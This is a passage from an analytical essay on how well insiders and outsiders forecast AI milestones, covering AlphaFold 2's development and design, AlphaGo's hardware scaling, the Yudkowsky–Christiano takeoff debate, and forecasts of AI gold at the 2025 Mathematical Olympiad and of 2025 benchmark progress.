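Outsiders did not see the first AlphaFold's results until the conference that December. When AlQuraishi published his forecast that month, DeepMind was already testing parts of the program's replacement.

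Then progress stalled. In the Association of Marshall Scholars' profile *The Prediction Problem*, Jumper recalls several months when the team was rebuilding and improving the system, "but it wasn't better" than the first AlphaFold. Passing the old score was a relief, because DeepMind's leaders were telling the team that it should do really well. The profile gives the wrong years for both CASP rounds, so we can't use it to date the stall, which probably fell mostly in 2019.

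At some point the team also started over on how it used related sequences. It hid parts of the aligned sequences and trained a network to fill them in, which the network could do only by learning which positions change together. The team also added attention, a method described below. In his slides, Jumper calls the result "almost immediately better than our earlier work", but he does not say whether this change ended the stall.

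The team tested each new version on about 100 proteins and ranked it against all the earlier ones. Most ideas failed. Jumper says on Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026) that a researcher who is wrong nine times out of ten is doing very well. Somebody once deleted the remaining layers of the kind used for images without replacing them, and the smaller network was more accurate.

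Jumper told Saplakoglu that the first version of AlphaFold 2 was "terrible, but not as terrible as we expected". Later its accuracy rose so much that he found it "actually terrifying", because results that look too good usually mean something is wrong. The team checked and found no mistake.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the finished system. AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for sequences related to the target and arranges them in an alignment, a table with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. A second table has an entry for every pair of positions. Earlier methods usually reduced the alignment to a summary of each pair before passing it to the network, whereas AlphaFold 2 gives the network the sequences themselves.

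Both tables then pass through 48 blocks of a network called the Evoformer, and each block revises both of them. Its main operation is attention, which updates each entry with a weighted average of other entries. The network works out the weights from the entries' contents. Leaving out some details, the weight that position *i* gives to position *j* in the alignment is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}+b_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}+b_{ik}}}$$

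Here *s* measures how relevant one position looks to the other, and *b* is a bonus from the pair table. A bonus of 2 multiplies a position's weight by *e*², or about 7.4, relative to positions with no bonus. The network's current guess about the shape therefore affects how it reads the sequences. The sequences also affect the guess. Each block multiplies the alignment's entries for two positions, sums the products over all the sequences and uses the total to update the pair table. This is a learned version of the older search for mutations that occur in pairs.

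The pair table also has to make geometric sense. If amino acids A and B are 5 ångströms apart, and so are B and C, then A and C can't be more than 10 ångströms apart. The Evoformer encourages this consistency by updating each pair with information from the other two sides of every triangle it belongs to.

Next, the structure module turns the tables into a three-dimensional shape. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid body and starts with all of them at the same point. Over eight rounds it moves and turns them into place. At first it does not force neighbours in the chain to stay joined, because turning one link in a joined chain swings everything beyond it. A final clean-up repairs any broken links, but does not make the prediction more accurate by CASP's main score.

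During training, the network learns from an error that compares the predicted and true positions of the atoms from many viewpoints:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\left(c,\ \lVert \hat{x}_i^{(k)} - x_i^{(k)} \rVert\right)$$

The two positions are those of atom *i* as seen from amino acid *k*, and *c* limits how much any one atom can count, so a single misplaced region cannot dominate the total as it can with RMSD. Jumper thinks this measure was one of the early breakthroughs.

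AlphaFold 2 then feeds its output back in and runs the network again, which the team calls recycling. Jumper and colleagues tracked the predicted structures of some 2020 CASP proteins through four passes, or 192 blocks in total. The network found the right structure for LmrP early. Its prediction for Orf8, a coronavirus protein, changed several times and took nearly all the blocks to reach its final form.

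The program also estimates its own accuracy by predicting, for each amino acid, a score from 0 to 100 for how well it has reproduced the distances to nearby atoms. Jumper and colleagues checked these estimates on 10,795 protein chains newer than any in the training data. On average, a chain with a predicted score of 80 had a true score of about 79. The correlation was 0.76, so the estimates explain about 58 percent of the variation in accuracy between chains.

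The team also used these estimates in training. It ran the network on about 350,000 sequences, kept the predictions with high estimated accuracy, and trained a new network on both these and the experimental structures.

### One leap or many small steps?

CASP measured AlphaFold in 2018 and again in 2020, so outsiders saw the whole improvement at once. Jumper puts it at about 30 GDT points. If the new design started 2 points behind the old one in October 2018 and reached its full accuracy by May 2020, it gained about 32 points in 19 months, or 1.7 a month. CASP's average for the best free-modelling predictions rose by about 0.5 points a month between 2016 and 2018. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different proteins, and the 19-month average hides the stall and any sudden jumps. Jumper and colleagues' paper does not show how the internal scores rose over time.

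It does report ablations, experiments in which the team removed part of the system to measure the loss in accuracy. On Machine Learning Street Talk, Jumper says almost all the losses were small. Many readers credited AlphaFold 2's success to a form of attention in the structure module that gives the same result however the protein is turned in space. Without it, the system lost 2 to 2.5 of the 30 points. Jumper compares the whole advance to 18 doubles in baseball rather than one or two home runs.

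The ablations are weaker evidence for gradual progress than they look, because they measure how much the finished system loses without a part, not how much the team gained when it added that part. When the team removed both recycling and the structure module's special attention, the score fell by 12 to 15 points. Suppose removing recycling alone lowers the score by 3 points. Then adding the special attention gains about 2 points if the system already has recycling, but about 10 if it doesn't. Jumper explains that the team had solved most problems in two ways, so either solution could largely make up for the loss of the other.

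Some steps may therefore have been large when the team took them, which would fit the "enormous increases" in accuracy that Saplakoglu describes. But no single ingredient explains the result, since even the most damaging ablation left AlphaFold 2 about 15 points ahead of its predecessor.

Jumper also says that the two versions trained on the same experimental structures, so the gain came from the design. He cites work by AlQuraishi's laboratory, which retrained AlphaFold 2 on 1 percent of the archive and found that it still beat the first AlphaFold. He concludes that the new ideas were worth 100 times as much data. But he also gives the size of the reduced set as about 15,000 structures out of 150,000, which would be 10 percent and would make the factor 10.

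### When the team had reason to be confident

To test whether AlphaFold 2 would be useful to biologists, the team chose about 50 papers from leading journals that had used a new protein structure to explain what the protein does. Saplakoglu reports that AlphaFold 2 came close to the experimental structure each time but missed details that the experimenters had learned from. Jumper felt as if he had finished a race and then found out there was a second half. The team spent six more months making small improvements, then tested AlphaFold 2's usefulness again a few weeks before CASP released its first proteins. This time Jumper was satisfied.

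CASP ran from May to July 2020, which puts the second test around April and the first around October 2019. If Jumper remembers the six months correctly, DeepMind had predictions close to the experimental structures of about 50 important proteins roughly a year before it announced the result. By then it had good reason to expect to win, since the first AlphaFold had won in 2018 with much less accurate predictions.

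The team had less reason to be sure of meeting its own standard. In his Nobel slides, Hassabis says predictions needed an average error below 1 ångström to be useful to experimenters. Whether AlphaFold 2 achieved this in 2020 depends on the measure. Jumper and colleagues give a median error of 0.96 ångströms over 95 percent of each protein, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. DeepMind's announcement gives about 1.6 ångströms, without excluding the other 5 percent.

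On DeepMind's podcast in November 2025, Jumper said that the team was "very sure it worked even before we entered CASP" and knew roughly how it would score. He was recalling this five years later, as a winner, but what the team did in 2020 gives his account some support. That year DeepMind predicted the structures of several coronavirus proteins before anyone knew them, and experimenters later confirmed the prediction for one, ORF3a. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* also reports that the team could tell from the program's error estimates that it had done poorly on one coronavirus protein.

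The team still had reasons to doubt its test scores. A team that keeps choosing the best of many versions on the same 100 proteins will sometimes choose one that scored well by luck. If useless changes shift the average score up or down at random, typically by 0.3 points, the best of 100 such changes will look about 0.75 points better than the original. Over many rounds, these errors can add up to an improvement that disappears on new proteins. Jumper says the team used newer structures to enlarge its test set, not its training set, which reduces this risk. CASP's proteins are also harder than average, as Bouatta and colleagues point out, so a good score on ordinary proteins might not carry over to CASP.

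When John Moult of CASP called with the news a few months before the conference, Jumper cursed out loud. His reaction suggests that he didn't already know the result, though he may have sworn from relief.

The main events differ in how well anyone can date them:

| Event | Date | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|
| Early end-to-end test, 2 points behind | About October 2018 | Jumper's slides from 2024 |
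| New system passes the first AlphaFold | Unknown, probably 2019 | Jumper's undated recollection |
| First test on about 50 papers | About October 2019 | Worked back from the second test |
| Second test of usefulness | About April 2020 | Recollection, "a few weeks" before CASP |
| Blind predictions for CASP | May to July 2020 | CASP's timetable |

There is better evidence of what insiders expected from AlphaGo than from AlphaFold 2. Hassabis gave a date for AlphaGo in front of an audience in February 2015, and a listener wrote it down the next day. None of these accounts of AlphaFold 2 contains a forecast that anyone at DeepMind put on record before the summer of 2020. But there is better evidence of what AlphaFold 2 could do before the public heard about it, because DeepMind had to send its predictions to CASP without seeing the answers, whereas AlphaGo first beat a professional in private.

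### How the assessors ruled out error

CASP exists partly because researchers in this field had fooled themselves before. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues recall in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that some successes reported in the early 1990s may have involved proteins whose structures the predictors already knew. CASP's blind test was meant to prevent that, but it would fail if someone obtained the unpublished structures.

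That possibility came up in August 2020, when the organisers and assessors met online to discuss the anonymous group 427. Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, said that the group was either "close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Lupas's laboratory responded by offering its unsolved protein as a test, since there was no known structure to copy.

The laboratory did have X-ray measurements of the protein. When X-rays pass through a crystal, detectors record how bright the scattered waves are, but not how their peaks and troughs line up. Calculating the structure requires both. If researchers have an accurate enough model of the protein, they can use it to estimate the missing alignment, combine that with the measured brightness and refine the result. The method usually fails if the model is too inaccurate.

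AlphaFold 2's model, with a GDT_TS of about 80, was accurate enough to use as a starting point. The next best groups scored about 55. Their models had the right overall shape, but Lupas and colleagues say they had too many local errors to be good starting points. The test checked the prediction against data that the predictors had never seen, and it distinguished a very good model from a roughly correct one.

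One protein was not enough to confirm the other results, and AlQuraishi had worried that 2020 might have been an easy year. The organisers measured the proteins' difficulty and found them harder than those of the previous few rounds. An easy set would also have helped the other teams, but AlphaFold 2 produced the best model for 88 of 97 proteins, while the first AlphaFold had been best on only about a third.

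In 2021 Jumper and colleagues tested the program on a much larger sample of 3,144 chains deposited after the training data's cutoff date, excluding those with close relatives in the training set. The median error, measured across 95 percent of each chain, was 1.46 ångströms. That is worse than the 0.96 in CASP, but the larger test scored whole chains, including how their sections fit together, while the CASP figure comes from scoring each section separately.

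## Why did outside forecasts miss?

A forecaster who extrapolates from past performance assumes, usually without saying so, that the people and money behind it will stay about the same, but in Go they changed. The day before the Seoul match, Brundage argued that Go had two records of past performance, one for small teams with little hardware and one for large teams with a lot. Forecasters had extended the small-team record, and people compared their forecasts with a large team's result.

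### What more hardware bought

Brundage looked up the hardware other Go programs used and found none with more than about 36 ordinary processors (CPUs). Facebook's program used up to 64 graphics processors (GPUs), which run neural networks much faster. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. AlphaGo also had a team of 15 to 20 people, compared with one or two at Facebook.

DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, allowing two seconds a move. With 48 CPUs and one GPU, its Elo rating was about 2,200, only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen. With the most hardware, its rating was well above 3,000. Extra hardware alone had raised the program from amateur to professional strength. The table combines Brundage's lowest figure with two ratings from the AlphaGo paper.

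| Version of AlphaGo | GPUs | Elo rating | Points gained per doubling of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine, one GPU | 1 | about 2,200 | |
| One machine, eight GPUs | 8 | 2,890 | 230 |
| Many machines | 176 | 3,140 | 56 |

Brundage plotted the ratings against the number of GPUs and extended the line to the rough equivalent of five minutes a move, closer to what AlphaGo would have in Seoul. The line reached about 3,500, which was Lee Sedol's level. Five minutes is 150 times as long as two seconds, or 7.2 doublings, and the last row of the table leads to nearly the same answer:

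$$3140 + 56 \times \log_2 150 \approx 3545$$

The projection assumes that extra thinking time is equivalent to extra GPUs, and that each doubling keeps adding as many points at higher levels of skill. Brundage admitted that the second assumption might be wrong, but noted that in technology forecasting a naive model is often better than no model. The second assumption is shakier because the gain per doubling had already fallen from 230 points to 56. If it had fallen by the same factor again, to about 14, the extra time would have added only 100 points and left AlphaGo well below Lee's level.

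Brundage expected DeepMind to improve the program as well as the hardware. He also noticed that Hassabis seemed confident, and concluded that AlphaGo had "a very good chance" of winning. He gave no probability, but he was right, and he reached his conclusion partly by asking what a large budget could buy. The Seoul result doesn't test the projection, since both the program and its hardware had changed by then.

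Nobody outside DeepMind could have made this calculation before 27 January 2016, when the hardware tests appeared in the AlphaGo paper. Until then, forecasters could only ask the question in general terms, as Champandard's gathering of game specialists did.

### Hardware needs a method that can use it

Large computers had not made the older programs as strong as professionals. Even in 2008, when MoGo played a match on a supercomputer, no program beat a professional without a handicap of at least seven stones.

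AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone can't be neatly divided between hardware and method. The October version was rated about 1,200 points above Crazy Stone, but the lead was about 270 points when AlphaGo ran on one GPU and only slightly more CPUs than Crazy Stone used. The other 940 points, more than three-quarters of the lead, came with extra hardware. Some of the credit for them still belongs to the method, because AlphaGo had neural networks to run on that hardware, while Crazy Stone did not use GPUs at all. Brundage suggested the missing experiment, which was to run Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster of similar size.

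AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version that learned without human games, is better evidence that the method mattered. It played on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, and Silver and colleagues rated it at 5,185, about 2,000 points above the version that beat Fan Hui. At 56 points per doubling of hardware, the older version would have needed 36 doublings, or about 70 billion times as much hardware, to match it. Ratings from games between related programs exaggerate such gaps, but not by enough for hardware alone to explain this one.

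AlphaGo Zero did need a great deal of hardware for training. OpenAI, another AI laboratory, estimated that the computation used to train the most demanding AI systems rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and AlphaGo Zero. It doubled every 3.4 months, far faster than in earlier decades. AlexNet took about 0.006 petaflop/s-days, which implies about 1,700 for AlphaGo Zero. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does 10^15 operations a second. Anyone who assumed in 2014 that researchers would use only somewhat bigger computers each year was relying on a trend that had already ended.

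OpenAI also listed important results that needed very little computation. One was the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*, which made attention the central operation of a neural network. Attention was later central to AlphaFold 2 too. Training the paper's network took 0.089 units, less than a ten-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero needed.

### Proteins had plenty of people

The hardware explanation does not fit AlphaFold 2 well. AlQuraishi wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that training took about 128 TPUs for several weeks, which was a lot for a university but unsurprising for this kind of problem. According to OpenAI's figures, one search for better network designs had already used 800 GPUs for four weeks by 2017, although those chips were slower. AlQuraishi was more puzzled by how much computing the finished program needed. Hassabis had said that a single prediction took 5 to 40 GPUs for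 hours or days, and AlQuraishi could see nothing in the design that would require so much.

Protein structure prediction also had plenty of researchers. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi estimated that dozens of academic groups, with people "numbering in the (low) hundreds", were working on it in 2018. DeepMind had about ten people. He contrasted the field with Go, where only a handful of people had worked on programs and nobody outside the game needed the problem solved.

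AlQuraishi blamed the way academic groups work. They kept their discoveries to themselves until CASP, which took place every two years. In 2018 Jinbo Xu's group was predicting distances between amino acids but had a simple method for building the protein's shape, while Yang Zhang's group had an elaborate method for building the shape but was still predicting only which amino acids were in contact. AlQuraishi thought the two groups could perhaps have rivaled the first AlphaFold if they had combined their work. Universities also employed almost no well-paid software engineers, and he suspected that much of DeepMind's success came from engineering.

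He was harsher about the pharmaceutical industry. Some companies held private collections of protein structures that matched or exceeded the public archive for certain protein families. Drug companies had far more use for good predictions than Google did, yet they had spent almost nothing on new methods. To show how odd this was, he asked readers to imagine a drug company entering an image-recognition contest and beating every technology firm, none of which had bothered to fund the work.

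After the 2020 result, he credited the AlphaFold team's talent and dedication first and its organisation second. Researchers at DeepMind had few administrative duties and stayed for years, whereas a university laboratory keeps losing its students just as they become skilled. They also had less reason to compete with each other. The abstract describing AlphaFold 2 listed 18 joint first authors, which would be very unusual in a field where careers depend on individual credit.

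AlQuraishi called the 2018 passage a rant and the 2020 one "armchair sociology", and he was a competitor explaining a defeat. Still, his account helps explain how ten people could overtake a large field. Forecasters failed to allow for a coordinated effort that included engineers, which they would have missed if they had only counted researchers or computers.

### What RoseTTAFold shows

In the summer of 2021, before DeepMind had published its full method, David Baker's group released RoseTTAFold, an academic program that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. TechCrunch went further in a headline that appears in the comments under *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, reporting that researchers had matched AlphaFold 2 with a faster, free model.

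This is good evidence that a university group had enough data, computing power and skill by then. It is much weaker evidence that one would have succeeded by 2021 without DeepMind, because everyone knew from the announcement that the problem could be solved. AlQuraishi thought this knowledge was the most important change, and wrote that nobody knew a solution was possible before AlphaFold 2.

DeepMind had also revealed part of its method. AlQuraishi complained that its conference talk was "heavy on ideas and insinuations" and gave almost no detail, but he could still identify the program's four main parts.

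Researchers outside DeepMind had been working on most of these ideas. AlQuraishi had built an end-to-end program, and so had John Ingraham and colleagues. AlQuraishi's group had also spent two years on networks that work directly in three dimensions, but the computation these networks needed had slowed the group down. Baker's group, like DeepMind, gave its program the known structures of related proteins. Even letting the network read the related sequences directly, which AlQuraishi considered the most important part, had simpler precedents.

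The pieces were therefore available in 2020, but nobody outside DeepMind knew that this combination would work, or how well. A researcher needs to know that before committing two years to a project, but a forecaster only had to notice that several groups held parts of a possible solution and allow a reasonable chance that one of them would soon put the parts together. By 2020, several groups had also overtaken the 2018 version of AlphaFold, which showed how quickly they could copy an idea once they had seen it work.

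### What secrecy explains

Secrecy explains some missed forecasts much better than others, depending on when they were made. Coulom gave *Wired* his ten-year estimate in the first half of 2014, the year DeepMind's Go project began. There was little unpublished work to hide then, so secrecy can't explain his forecast. By the end of that year, DeepMind and the Edinburgh group had both published networks that could choose good moves, so secrecy also can't explain why anyone who had read those papers would keep repeating a ten-year forecast.

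It does explain much of the error in the winter of 2015–16, in the first Metaculus forecast and among the Go players who expected Lee to win.

The protein case falls in between. Knowing about DeepMind's early end-to-end test would have helped AlQuraishi when he published his forecast in December 2018. But the new design had not yet matched the old one, so the test would hardly have justified predicting a median score of 92 in 2020.

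Fast projects also leave fewer clues. AlQuraishi argued that if DeepMind had taken ten years over the problem instead of four, several laboratories would have worked out its ideas gradually and published them along the way. As it was, DeepMind might have tried many approaches, but everyone else would hear only about the one that worked. He was worried about the loss to science, but forecasters would also have used those papers to see the result coming.

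### Experts and their own tools

Specialists may also have judged the problem by the limits of the methods they knew. Coulom made his forecast when the kind of tree-search program he had helped invent had stopped improving. In structural biology, researchers were used to predicting contacts and passing them to an elaborate program that tried many possible shapes. AlQuraishi wrote that this routine was so entrenched that most researchers struggled to see it as unnecessary. Much of the criticism of his own program was that it skipped the search and went straight to a shape.

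DeepMind's team shared the habit until halfway through the 2018 round. The team stood out more for how fast it could test its initial beliefs than for the beliefs themselves.

Having the right kind of tool does not seem to have been enough to forecast well. AlQuraishi had built an end-to-end program two years before AlphaFold 2, yet he recalls being too pessimistic about fine detail by most of a decade. Michael Bowling, whose specialty was poker, predicted that computers would beat the best Go players within five years. These two examples count against attachment to old tools as the main cause of the missed forecasts, but they are too few to rule it out.

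Brundage offered a simpler reason to distrust Coulom's ten-year figure. It was a guess given to a reporter, and research on forecasting had already shown that explicit models tend to beat intuitive judgement. AlQuraishi's forecast was better partly because he started from a measured trend. He was off by two years on predicting a protein's overall shape, while Coulom was off by about eight.

### The argument over AlphaGo

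Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagree about which of these causes mattered most. They care because the answer is evidence about whether much more capable AI will arrive gradually or with little warning.

Yudkowsky holds that a small technical change can produce a large jump in performance. In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he says that AlphaGo contained "a very small amount of innovation" compared with earlier AI but still broke the trend in Go. One could find forerunners of its technology, but their playing strength would not form a smooth line on a graph.

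Yudkowsky had made a similar case in 2017 against the economist Robin Hanson, who expected progress to depend on knowledge and components built up by many firms. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* pointed out that AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. In about two years, programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional without free stones to being far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky also admitted that he had not foreseen AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its gains.

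Christiano thinks AlphaGo's jump looks large mainly because so few people had been trying. Progress is easier in an area that has had little investment, so a sudden investment produces sudden progress. He put the public trend at about one stone, or 200 Elo points, a year from 1980 to 2015, and by that measure AlphaGo was almost exactly on schedule. The best programs of 2012 were around 4 or 5 dan, and the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger, with about one of those stones due to extra hardware.

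His calculation depends on starting in 2012, just before the plateau. The result looks like normal progress only to someone who expected the field to make up the progress it missed during the plateau.

AlphaGo Zero was harder for Christiano to explain. By his figures, it was rated about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years on the earlier trend but took five, putting it 11 years ahead. Some of the gain came from hardware and some from self-play, which inflates ratings. He first estimated that the program was about five years ahead, but after redoing the calculation he settled on roughly ten and agreed that this was a lot more. So if any Go program arrived a decade early on the measured trend, it was AlphaGo Zero in 2017 rather than the version that beat Lee Sedol.

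Yudkowsky suspected Christiano of choosing a scale that made the past look predictable. Christiano replied that a stone in his figures meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that he had taken the trend from a graph made before AlphaGo.

Chess supports Christiano to some extent. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump the article singles out, in 2008, was worth four years. Progress in Go also looks gradual over a long enough period, since Grace finds that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. But they went from strong amateur to champion in little over a year once DeepMind took up the problem.

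AlphaFold is harder for Christiano to explain, because hundreds of researchers had been competing in public for years to predict protein structures. He could answer that the field had plenty of people but, as AlQuraishi said, was short of engineers and company money. Yudkowsky cited AlphaFold 2 as evidence for his own view, saying that only DeepMind knew how to combine many pieces that others already had. RoseTTAFold suggests that DeepMind's lead in combining them lasted less than a year.

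### What a curve from inside DeepMind would show

One question raised on Issawiki is whether progress also jumped suddenly inside DeepMind, or only in what the public saw. DeepMind has published enough ratings to give a rough picture of its internal progress. The December 2014 network lost about nine in ten games to the Go program Pachi, which puts it near 940 on the AlphaGo paper's rating scale.

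| Version | Date | Elo rating | Points gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without search | December 2014 | about 940 | |
| Beat Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,144 | 220 |
| Beat Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 119 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Published October 2017 | 5,185 | 76 |

About 940 of the points AlphaGo gained by October 2015 came from running on many GPUs instead of one. Excluding those points, it gained about 126 a month, close to the 119 a month it gained over the next five months. Public programs had gained an average of about 14 a month since 2008. Progress therefore looks more like a sudden ninefold increase in the rate of improvement than a single jump. This estimate is very rough because the March 2016 version also ran on new hardware and AlphaGo Zero was finished some time before its publication.

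There could also be a large jump between any two of the four data points. One design choice, averaging rollouts with the value network, accounted for about 700 rating points in the finished single-machine program. If the team added it in a single week, the team's internal graph would show a sudden jump.

Issawiki suggests asking how many designs DeepMind tried and how good the second-best one was. AlphaGo probably came from many small improvements if the runner-up was nearly as strong, and mostly from one idea if it was far behind. Christiano would rather plot playing strength against money spent on research, and expects the line to be fairly smooth. DeepMind has not published the figures for either test.

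If AlphaGo improved smoothly in DeepMind's internal tests, Yudkowsky would have to accept that someone who knew the test results and budget could have predicted the result of the Lee match. This would not help Christiano much in arguing that the public could have predicted it, because he would have to grant that one laboratory can make many years' worth of progress between two papers. A sudden jump in the internal results would be worse for him if the team and its hardware had stayed the same size, because he could no longer attribute the jump to investment.

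Hanson thought neither result would matter much for AI in general. He argued that small teams often make large, secret improvements to a single product, such as a Go program, but that a system that could do most human work would be more like a whole economy. He asked those who disagreed to collect data on many software projects and show that AI progress comes in larger jumps.

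## Do later AI milestones show the same gap between insiders and outsiders?

AlphaGo and AlphaFold are famous partly because they came early, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose experts forecast dates for ten milestones, and their errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of five years. The experts have no bias, yet the milestone that comes earliest relative to its forecast will be almost eight years early on average. Anyone who studied only that milestone would think the experts were far too cautious. A fairer test uses forecasts recorded before anyone knew which milestones would come early, and includes the milestones that came late.

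### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students write full proofs for six problems, in two sessions of four and a half hours each. In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six, just enough for gold. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's announcement that its model scored 35 points out of 42 without tools or internet access. OpenAI hired former medallists to grade its model's proofs, while the Olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's.

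Three years earlier, 169 superforecasters and subject experts had put probabilities on this result in a tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their answers with what happened. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also argued over AlphaGo, had discussed the same medal in November 2021. Christiano gives both men's figures in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

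| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Domain experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |

All four scores are poor, and Yudkowsky's is only the least bad. Christiano proposed to settle the matter in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two men gave to the outcome:

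$$\log_2 \frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \qquad\qquad \log_2 \frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13$$

Yudkowsky gained one bit when an AI won a gold medal. If no AI had won one by the end of 2025, Christiano would have gained about an eighth of a bit. A commenter objected that one bit was no reason to trust Yudkowsky twice as much, because neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano largely agreed.

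Christiano also wrote down beforehand how a gold medal would change his estimates, which forecasters rarely do. He would raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40 percent, and his chance of a very abrupt takeoff in AI abilities from 30 percent to 50 percent. He said he would raise both estimates less if the AI won without solving the hardest problem. In 2025 neither model solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest by his definition.

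He put the chance at 8 percent mostly to allow for luck, since some Olympiad problems are nearly mechanical and an AI had four yearly attempts at a favourable set. A former medallist replied that a dedicated program might have scored 35 points on the 2015 problems by brute calculation, without coming close to solving the sixth. Both were thinking largely of specialised solvers, but the systems that won in 2025 were general language models that wrote proofs in ordinary prose.

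Some outsiders had been much more optimistic. On Manifold, a site where people trade with play money, one trader reported pushing the price in a market on the bet down from 58 percent to 40. A price that one person can move by 18 points is a weak measure of what a crowd expects, but it was closer to the outcome than any figure in the table.

By the summer of 2025 the public evidence was far better. *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, published by the research group Epoch AI shortly before the contest, noted that DeepMind's specialised system AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems in 2024. The best general models could already solve two of six on a similar American contest. Traders in Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?* put the chance at 63 to 70 percent at one stage. A commenter there said real-money markets were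 near 30 percent, though another trader suspected those markets were about an open-source model.

Epoch AI argued afterwards, in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do. If so, the advance in July was small, and most of the surprising progress had happened in public between 2022 and early 2025.

### What OpenAI's own staff expected

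OpenAI's researchers don't seem to have been much better at forecasting the medal. Three of them described their expectations soon afterwards in *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. In Alex Wei's first week at the company, his colleague Noam Brown asked him when a model would win gold. Wei, who went on to do most of the work himself, thought 2025 was "really unlikely".

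About two months before the contest, Brown offered to bet on gold. Another OpenAI researcher told him there was "really no chance" and said he would happily take odds that implied a probability below one in three, but didn't place the bet because he thought it would be bad form to bet against his own team. Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the team, recalled that the model still had to improve quite a bit a month or two before the contest. Wei says they felt they had a good chance but weren't certain.

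These expectations were recalled afterward, and a team that has just won has some reason to make its success sound unlikely. But when Brown announced the result, he had already written, in a passage Willison quotes, that people at a leading laboratory usually know what the best models can do "months before anyone else", and that this result had surprised even many researchers at OpenAI.

The ideas had started to come together about six months before the contest, and three people did the final work in two months. Brown recalls that colleagues stayed a little sceptical even after strong evidence had begun to appear that the method worked. So a researcher could work for the company, hear about the project and still rate the model's chances lower than amateurs on Manifold did. Any advantage belonged to a few people close to the experiments, who had it for only a few months.

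### Many forecasts at once

The tournament had 172 questions, 38 of which have known answers. Besides the Olympiad, the forecasters were too cautious about three tests of language models, which covered competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects and understanding of long texts. Across all four AI results, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and domain experts gave them 24.6 percent.

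Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, found the same kind of error earlier. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), he asked professional forecasters in mid-2021 to predict scores on the mathematics and exam tests. Progress outran their forecasts, and did so again in a follow-up for 2023. But AI experts were even more cautious than the forecasters in Steinhardt's study, while in the tournament they were less cautious. The two studies share two tests and cover much of the same rapid progress, so they aren't two independent confirmations that people underestimate AI.

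The tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in carbon removal, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either did no better than a rule that extended the current trend or one that assumed no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

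A larger survey at the end of 2024 asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the 421 respondents as mostly junior people with some experience of AI. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so this group was the most likely of any outsiders to expect too much.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Latest starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
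|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

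Two of the forecasts were almost exactly right, but the respondents overestimated the gain on SWE-bench Verified, expecting 16 points when the actual gain was nine. They underestimated the gain on Cybench, expecting 27 points when it was 47, partly because they overestimated how reluctant laboratories would be to publish high hacking scores.

The worst miss was on revenue. Some of the error came from an outdated starting figure, since the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than the rest.

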